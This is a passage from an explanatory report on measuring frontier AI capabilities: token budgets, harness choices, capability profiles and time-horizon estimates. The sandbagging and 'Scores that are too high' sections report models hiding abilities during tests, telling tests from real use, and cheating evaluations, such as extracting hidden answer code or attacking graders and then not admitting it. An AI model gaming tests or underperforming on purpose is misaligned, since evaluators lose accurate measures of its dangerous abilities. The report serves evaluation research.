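The token budget therefore has a large effect on any measure based on task length. AISI estimated that, 80% of the time, the leading models could complete cyber tasks up to about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens per task and up to about 14 hours long with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the previous year, the estimated trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so evaluators who kept the lower budget would have underestimated both the latest models and the speed of progress.

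More computation does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that gains are greatest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The best way to use the tokens also depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that dividing them among separate attempts worked best on standalone questions and worst on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a computer system.

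The practical solution is to raise the budget until the score stops rising. If evaluators run out of money before then, they should report the score as a lower bound. METR (2026) similarly says, in a note on metrics of model ability, that a raw score is fine if extra spending makes little difference, but that otherwise the metric has to account for the spending.

### Two harnesses for one test

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore to discover the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

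ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran it both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses a long history instead of leaving the model to rely on its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the test's semi-private games:

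| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra did far better on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

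OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already explained why this might happen. When OpenAI's researchers watched the older GPT-5.6 Sol play, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a large effect too.

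Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On that same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The remaining 37 points came from the change of harness.

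Astra's score with the Standard harness is better for comparing it with other models, and its score with the Provider Adapter is better for judging what it can do in practice, because OpenAI's customers can use the same features. A shared harness can still put a model at a disadvantage by removing something the model learned to rely on in training.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

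Evaluators rarely know a model's true ability, so they can't easily tell whether their elicitation has worked. Researchers have dealt with this by hiding a known ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed a model's real ability, and the researchers measured how much of that ability they could recover without the password. They tested programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, multiple-choice questions and a simple artificial task, mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters.

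Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. If the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, they could usually recover most of the ability by rewarding the model for those answers. Training on poor demonstrations alone left the model short of its real ability, however many they used. This is a problem when testing for abilities beyond those of human experts, because there may be nobody who can write a good demonstration.

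*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, in which people looked for hidden abilities without knowing which models had them. "Sandbagging" means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd habits to confuse the investigation. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity to identify the sandbaggers. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They wrongly suspected all three harmless models and cleared one that was hiding abilities on several tests.

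The investigators then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also fine-tune the models, and got two of the five right. Later analysis showed that training on one correct demonstration of a test restored full performance on that test in both of the models that hid abilities. The investigators had not had time to try this on every test, and training on other tests did not work. Fine-tuning also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

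Whether a model underperformed deliberately matters less to someone who only wants to measure its ability. If the model improves a great deal after one demonstration, its earlier score was too low either way. Evaluators can therefore fine-tune a model on a few correct solutions before they report a low score on a dangerous task.

A later experiment had similar success without fine-tuning during recovery. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) worked on the internal activity of eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and full performance.

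These success rates may be too optimistic for future models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if an ability is trivial to recover, recovering it shows only that the researchers hid it badly. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Their results come from one team of investigators working on two such password-locked models, both built from the same original.

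### Testing several checkpoints

Developers can also look for hidden abilities by testing several checkpoints of the same model. If an earlier checkpoint did well at a task and the final model does badly, later training may have removed the ability or merely stopped the model from showing it.

Anthropic tested multiple safety-trained and helpful-only checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Some checkpoints did better on chemical and biological tests, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. To be cautious, Anthropic included every checkpoint's scores in its assessment, and many of its reported results on dangerous capabilities come from whichever checkpoint scored highest.

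Taking the highest score guards against missing an ability, but it favours lucky results. Suppose five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50% on a 50-item test. If chance affects their scores independently, the highest will average about 58%. An evaluator who compared that with a single score from the previous model could wrongly conclude that the new model was better.

Anthropic also looked for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained checkpoints, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, unhelpfulness, or any sign that the tested model had considered these, and gave a general score for anything unusual or worrying.

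A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero or a concern score of at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. It also examined cases where scores had fallen a lot between earlier and later checkpoints and found no serious problems.

If the grader caught every explicit case, finding none in 1,000 transcripts would mean, with 95% confidence, that such cases made up less than about 0.3% of transcripts. But the check covered only what appeared in the text, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could easily have missed subtle underperformance that the model didn't mention. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use, even when its output didn't mention it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

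thezvi suggests comparing dangerous abilities with related harmless ones. A model that does well on ordinary biology but unexpectedly badly on the dangerous part of the subject deserves a closer look. This is only a reason to investigate, because models can have uneven abilities without hiding anything.

Outside testers may have little time for any of this. The UK institute, for example, had three working days to test an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. A negative finding after such a short test should carry less weight than one from a team that had weeks to improve its prompts and harness.

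### Scores that are too high

A score can also overstate what a model can do. One cause is contamination, which happens when test items leak into the training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test's items unaided but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It will score 100% on that fifth and 40% on the rest, or 52% overall. Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's score on old items with its score on new ones of the same difficulty.

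Models with internet access can also find leaked answers during the test. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, from 83.97% to 83.73%, because a better detection system had found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. In a version of the test where several copies of the model worked together, the system found 11 such answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those 11 problems again, the model still got eight right, so a model's use of a leaked answer doesn't prove that it couldn't have solved the problem without it.

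Some models try to exploit the test itself, for example by attacking the software that marks their answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope, and does not assume that the model intends to deceive. Every model AISI checked cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts, many of which may have failed, and AISI's automatic monitor may have missed others.

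Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes capability results, and says that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results.

Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, here the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

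| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of scoring cheating has a weakness. Counting it as failure penalises the model for tasks it might have completed honestly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of its 11 BrowseComp problems. Counting it as success credits the model with software engineering when it may only have found the answer. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

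METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. If there is time, evaluators can fix the fault in the test and rerun the affected tasks, so that they don't have to choose a rule.

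### What a report should state

AISI notes that, in earlier joint tests with other countries, small changes of method had a large effect on results. A claim such as "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore incomplete. Readers also need to know that it was the best of six effort settings, on the semi-private games, with a harness that kept the model's reasoning between moves. To make a score interpretable, a report should state:

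- which version of the model the evaluators tested, whether its refusals and filters were active, and how many checkpoints they tried if they give only the highest score;
- which version of the test they used, how many items it had, and whether the items were public before the model's training ended;
- the prompt and any worked examples;
- the harness, including the model's tools, its internet access and what it could remember between steps;
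- how many attempts the model had at each item, whether it learned that an answer was wrong, and whether the score is an average or the share of items solved at least once;
- the limit on tokens, time or money, and whether the score was still rising when the model reached it;
- any fine-tuning, and how closely the training examples resembled the test;
- how many runs ended in refusals or technical faults, and how these affected the score;
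- how the evaluators looked for leaked answers and cheating, how much they found, and what the score would be under other ways of counting it;
- the margin of error, and the scores of earlier models and people under the same conditions;
- who ran the test, how long they had, and whether the developer could review or block the results.

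## Measuring how unevenly a model's abilities are spread

Once evaluators have a score for each domain, they measure how far the model's strengths and weaknesses differ from its overall level.

### The jagged-frontier experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4, the most capable model then available, helped the consultants with realistic work. Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, to give a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it.

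About half the consultants invented a new shoe and planned its launch in 18 tasks, which ranged from listing ideas to writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple prompts. The other half advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply pasted in the materials.

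| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster on the shoe tasks and produced more and better work than those without it. On the brand case, they were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Training in prompts seemed to reduce their accuracy further, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was significant only at the 10% level. Graders who did not know the correct answer found the GPT-4 users' recommendations more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong. An evaluator who marks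 work on its general impression could also rate wrong answers too highly.

The experiment showed that a model may be able to do one task but not another that professionals consider comparable. It is much weaker evidence of how common this is, because the researchers used only one task beyond GPT-4's abilities and chose it because GPT-4 would struggle with it. The experiment also measured people using a model, so some of the drop in performance came from consultants relying on GPT-4 too much. A consultant who ignored it should have done as well as the group without AI.

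In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) gave 155 open-ended scientific questions to 30 versions of 19 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to keep proposing new ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Across models, the number of ideas correlated at 0.76 with results from an existing test of general creativity, but the two tests ranked the models differently. OpenAI's models did well on general questions but seemed to level off on scientific ones, while Anthropic's did better on scientific questions than their general results suggested.

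Mathur and colleagues also found that stronger models varied more from question to question, which they interpret as jaggedness. The scoring could produce much of that pattern by itself. Suppose a model has the same chance of running out of ideas after each idea, whatever the question. The number of ideas then has a standard deviation slightly larger than its mean, about 4.5 for a model that averages 4 ideas and 30.5 for one that averages 30. The stronger model's results would vary far more even if it were equally creative on every question. The differences in ranking between the two tests are better evidence of unevenness.

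### The spread of scores across domains

The simplest way to measure unevenness is to look at how widely a model's scores differ. Suppose two models take the same tests in four domains:

| Model | Cyber security | Mathematics | Biology | Planning | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 95 | 90 | 60 | 35 | 70 |

If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 90 in cyber security, only model B needs them. The mean doesn't distinguish the two models. The standard deviation is 0 for model A and about 24 for model B, but it would be the same if model B's 95 were in planning and its 35 in cyber security. Evaluators therefore need to see the individual scores as well as a measure of spread.

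In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 roughly matched Claude Fable 5 on a general index, but the company's Mythos-class models stayed ahead of Opus 5 on most cyber tests. The general index was therefore a poor guide to the models' relative cyber ability.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten cognitive domains, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The individual scores also matter under this definition, because a high total can hide a serious weakness. A system that could not form new memories would still score 90% if it had full marks in the other nine domains,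 whereas a person with the same deficit would need constant care.

Chance also affects the spread of a model's scores. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 70% in each of four domains, and each domain's test has 50 items. Each score would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 13 points by chance alone. A gap that size is therefore not enough to call a model uneven.

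A model's scores also vary because tests differ in difficulty. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports how a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored on four benchmarks used to test mathematical reasoning: 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Most of this spread comes from what the tests require, which ranges from little reasoning on GSM8K to a lot on OlymMATH Hard. The model did slightly worse on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, even though GPQA requires less reasoning, because GPQA also requires scientific knowledge.

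### Item response theory

To separate a model's ability from a test's difficulty, evaluators can borrow a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. The probability that the model gets the item right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply P rises with ability. For a model one unit above an item's difficulty, P is 62% if a is 0.5, 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. The earlier calculation about floors and ceilings used this formula with a = 1. For multiple-choice items, evaluators can add a guessing rate c, which makes the probability of a correct answer c + (1 − c)P. With four options and c at 25%, a model whose ability equals the difficulty would be right 62.5% of the time.

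Evaluators can't observe θ, a or b directly, so they give many models the same items and search for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. An item that only the strongest models get right receives a high difficulty estimate, and a model that gets many such items right receives a high ability estimate.

This version of the theory assumes that one ability accounts for all of a model's answers, so the cases where the theory predicts wrongly are informative too. Suppose a model's θ, estimated from all the items in a battery, is 2, and 40 of the cyber items have a difficulty of 2. The model should get about 20 of them right, give or take 3. If it gets 32 right, which would happen by luck about once in 10,000 tries, it is better at cybersecurity than its general ability implies.

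Zhou and colleagues object that the results depend on which models the evaluator includes. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so an ability (θ) of 2 has no meaning outside the group of models and items that produced it. Evaluators can partly solve this by keeping a fixed set of reference items, as examination boards do. But if a new kind of model does well on some items rated hard and badly on some rated easy, the old difficulty ratings no longer fit it well.

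### What remains after a general factor

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general factor lies behind this. Evaluators can apply the same idea to AI models, with scores instead of individual answers:

score of model i in domain j = average for domain j + (weight of domain j × general ability of model i) + remainder.

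A domain's weight measures how strongly scores in that domain rise with general ability. The remainder is the part of a model's score that neither the domain's average nor the model's general ability explains. A large positive remainder in a dangerous domain should worry an evaluator, because the model is better there than expected from its general ability.

Unlike the simple spread, this measure is not distorted when one domain's test is harder than another's. If every model scores 30 points lower in planning than in mathematics because the planning test is harder, the domain averages account for the difference and the remainders are unaffected. The same happens if the scores are lower because every model is poor at planning by human standards. The remainders show only how a model differs from other models, so an evaluator needs some other standard to find weaknesses that all of them share.

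### Rating each item by what it demands

Zhou and colleagues designed a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) that can measure a model without comparing it to others. The evaluator decides in advance which abilities each test item requires and how much of each.

The method has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal expression, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual an item is and how much time a competent person would need for it. A written rubric with examples describes each level from 0, for an item that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. A question whose answer depends on a character's false belief about where a marble is might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

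People would take too long to rate every item, so the researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. They compared a sample of its ratings with a consensus of five people, and agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. This makes it likely that people and GPT-4o interpret the rubrics in the same way, but it doesn't prove that a model needs the listed abilities to answer an item.

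The evaluator then runs a model on the items and estimates its ability on one scale at a time. For each level of natural science, for example, the evaluator uses only items whose other demands are no higher, so that science is likely to be the main obstacle. The evaluator then fits a curve to the success rates, with the same shape as in item response theory. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

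In the 2025 version of the work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On items where natural science was the main demand, the model scored 62% on average, and its ability was measured at 4.3. If an evaluator added many copies of the hardest items, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

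The researchers profiled 15 OpenAI and other models, from OpenAI's small Babbage-002, which got 10% of the items right, to its o1, which got 84%. Ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Training models to write out their reasoning made them better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, even when they had only 7 billion parameters. The result for other minds is less certain because it rests on only about 300 items.

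If these profiles describe real abilities, they should predict which new items a model will get right. The researchers trained a simple program for each model to predict success from an item's ratings. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The weighted average over the 15 models was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unseen tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones, and took 300 hours to train instead of four seconds.

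Predictions were least reliable for the reasoning models, where evaluators need them most. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers think the main reason is that their items covered too few of the possible combinations of demands. Very hard items were also scarce. The best models still succeeded well above 0% of the time at level 5, so the data could not show the level at which they would always fail. The researchers added an artificial point at level 20 to complete the curves, with a success rate of zero and half the total weight. Estimates above 5 therefore depend heavily on that assumption, and models have improved a great deal since o1.

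### A 2026 profile of eight capabilities

In August 2026, another team, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, applied a similar method to newer models in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They began with 18 capabilities that most adults share, such as memory, planning and understanding other people. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both rated how much of each capability the benchmark items required. Their ratings did not agree for attention or for memory for future tasks, so the researchers dropped those two capabilities. They combined the remaining 16 into eight groups, because items that required one capability in a group usually required the others too.

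Most items need several capabilities at once, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed. Prunty and colleagues calculate a margin for each capability an item needs: the model's capability, on a logarithmic scale, minus the level the item demands. They then combine an item's margins m₁ to mₖ into a single number:

z = α − log[(e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−mₖ)) / k],

where α is a constant shared by all the models. The probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The formula gives extra influence to the weakest capability. Suppose α is 0 and an item needs two capabilities, with margins of +3 and −1. A plain average of the margins would give a 73% chance of success, and the weaker margin alone would give 27%. The formula gives 42%, because strength in one capability only partly makes up for weakness in the other.

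The researchers tested six models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 items. The averages over the six were as follows:

| Capability | Share of items that need it | Accuracy on those items | Estimated capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory for facts | 99% | 59% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 59% | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 100% | 59% | 3.70 |
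| Memory for events | 50% | 56% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 94% | 57% | 1.99 |
| Reasoning about objects and their uses | 92% | 57% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 46% | 0.29 |

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The models look fairly even on accuracy, which ranges only from 46% to 65%, but the estimated capabilities range from 0.29 to 5.59. Almost every item requires language and memory for facts, so raw accuracy mixes those abilities with whatever else the item tests. The statistical model estimates which demand caused each failure.

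That makes the profile more informative, but more dependent on the model's assumptions. No item made a level-5 demand on any capability, so the estimate of 5.59 for factual memory is higher than anything the battery tested. The three lowest estimates were also the hardest to separate from the others. In a check with 20 simulated models, the method recovered the shape of their profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. But the simulated models followed the same formula the researchers used to analyse them, so the check doesn't show that real models follow it.

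All six models had similarly shaped profiles. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning score of 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best model, Gemini 3 Flash. A rough calculation, with every capability weighted equally, shows how unusual that score was. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.70 over the eight capabilities, about 0.7 above the average for all six models. Adding 0.7 to the average planning score of 1.99 predicts about 2.7, which leaves a remainder of nearly 1.6. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Flash predicts 2.36, almost exactly what it scored, so its above-average planning is explained by its higher scores overall.

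These results are for models working from text without tools. Prunty and colleagues point out that software that tracks objects for a model would in effect give it object permanence. Changing the harness can therefore alter a model's relative strengths and weaknesses as well as its overall level of ability.

### General factor or profile

Researchers disagree about how much of this detail evaluators need. Some argue that a general factor explains most of the variation between models, so one number is enough for most purposes. Capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into a single estimate, depend on this being at least roughly true. The correlation of 0.76 between general and scientific creativity supports the argument. So does another result from Prunty and colleagues, who asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered for their work and used the answers to judge how well each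 model suited 18 activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18, and the order of the other models changed very little.

Others hold that surprises come from the variation that the general factor doesn't explain. Evaluators can usually anticipate an improvement that comes with better general ability, because the model's other abilities improve too. They could not have identified Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in planning from the general index.

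A general factor can explain most of the variation in scores and still leave large errors when predicting individual scores. A correlation of 0.76 means that one score explains 58% of the variance in the other. Because variance is in squared units, the typical error in predicting one score from the other is still 65% as large as it would be with no information. If a general factor explained 80% of the variance in cyber scores, and those scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions would typically be wrong by about 9 points, and by more than 17 points for about one model in twenty.

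The share of variance that general ability explains also depends on which models researchers include. Suppose that across all the models of the past five years, general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, and skill specific to cybersecurity varies independently with a standard deviation of 9 points. General ability then explains 400/481, or 83%, of the variance in cybersecurity scores. If an evaluator includes only this year's leading models, and their general ability has a standard deviation of just 5 points, it explains only 25/106, or 24%, even though the specific skill varies as much as before. Researchers who study many old and new models can therefore find a dominant general factor that is little help to an evaluator choosing between two leading models.

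Zhou and colleagues add that the factors are unstable, since two analyses of language models a few months apart found different ones. Their own results also suggest that models can improve in more than one way, because larger models gained mainly in knowledge and reasoning models gained mainly in reasoning. As developers rely more on post-training, which they can aim at particular fields, a general factor may explain less of the variation in models' abilities.

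A general index is a good guide to how much testing a new model needs, because a model that scores much higher is likely to be better at dangerous tasks too. But a low or unchanged index is a poor reason to skip the tests in any one dangerous domain.

### How much depends on human expectations

Dell'Acqua and colleagues define jaggedness as a departure from what people would expect based on human abilities. By that standard, a pocket calculator is extremely jagged, because it can multiply eight-digit numbers but can't read a shopping list. People aren't surprised by this because they know what calculators are for.

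The scales in a capability profile also depend partly on human standards. When Prunty and colleagues wrote their rubrics, they treated level 1 as a demand most adults could meet and level 5 as one only a small minority could. They warn that level 4 on one scale is not equivalent to level 4 on another. If someone moved every demand for object permanence up by two levels, all six models' estimates would rise by about two, from an average of 0.29 to 2.29, and their profiles would look smoother, although the models had not changed. Saying that models are much worse at object permanence than at recalling facts therefore means that they are worse compared with what people can do.

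Comparisons between models on the same scale don't have this problem. Moving the levels for planning would change the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash by the same amount, so the gap of nearly 1.9 between them would remain. The two models were about equal on integrating and controlling information. This difference in their profiles doesn't depend on whether people consider planning and controlling information similar skills.

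Human expectations still matter for safety, because people use them to decide what to test and when to trust a model. The consultants in the 2023 experiment had little reason to suspect that GPT-4 would mislead them on the brand case. Any method that rates items by what they demand of a person has the same problem. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and practised skills while a model may succeed by matching patterns in its training data. They conclude that researchers must compare the predictions with how models perform in actual use to find out where the human ratings mislead.

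## Spotting a jump between one model and the next

A profile compares a model with others of its time. To tell whether a model has jumped ahead of its predecessors, an evaluator needs scores for a series of models, on a scale that still works when the newest is far better than the oldest. The evaluator also has to allow for chance, because even steady progress will produce some scores above the trend line and some below.

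### Capability indices

A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to provide such a series. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon reach the ceiling of a new test, and their scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. A capability index deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Examples are Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) and Anthropic's own version, AECI.

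Evaluators can build an index with the formula from item response theory, treating each benchmark as a single item. Models scored on two benchmarks link them. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 88%. If the benchmark's discrimination is 1, B is two units above A. On a new benchmark with the same discrimination, B scores 12% and a later model, C, scores 50%, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although A and C never took the same benchmark.

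An index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a score of 150 means nothing by itself. These choices don't affect the ratio between two growth rates, so an index is still useful for checking whether progress has sped up. But the ratio is only reliable if a point represents the same gain in capability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If only two or three hard benchmarks separate the newest models from older ones, misjudging the difficulty of those benchmarks will stretch or compress the top of the scale, making progress seem to speed up or slow down.

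In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no test questions, the perplexity of a model at the end of pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, which perplexity at the end of pre-training leaves out, so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed most of the improvement.

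### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon metric rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so very different tests can share one scale. According to Second Thoughts, METR's original 2025 study combined three sets of tasks, ranging from 66 small programming steps that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

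METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, P is 50%. The constant β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve again, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. METR looks for the values of h and β that make the model's results most probable.

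In December 2025 The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points are about 3.4 doublings apart, so β is about 0.4, which makes the curve shallow. The curve implies that Opus 4.5 would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but complete about a third of 16-hour ones.

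On this scale, steady progress means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted even then that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points, too few to establish this. After METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, the post put growth at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, which confirmed the faster pace.

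### Why the upper end is uncertain

To measure a horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are five that take a person 16 hours, and a model solves them all. A model with a 55% success rate at that length would solve all five only about one time in 20, so the true rate is probably higher. But with no failures, the result sets no upper limit on its horizon. If β is 0.4, a 55% success rate at 16 hours means a horizon of about 23 hours, a 90% rate means about 720 hours, and a 99% rate means about 46,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

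METR's published intervals show the same problem. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. For Opus 4.6, Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the lower limit of the interval was below the GPT-5.2 estimate. Lee concludes that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

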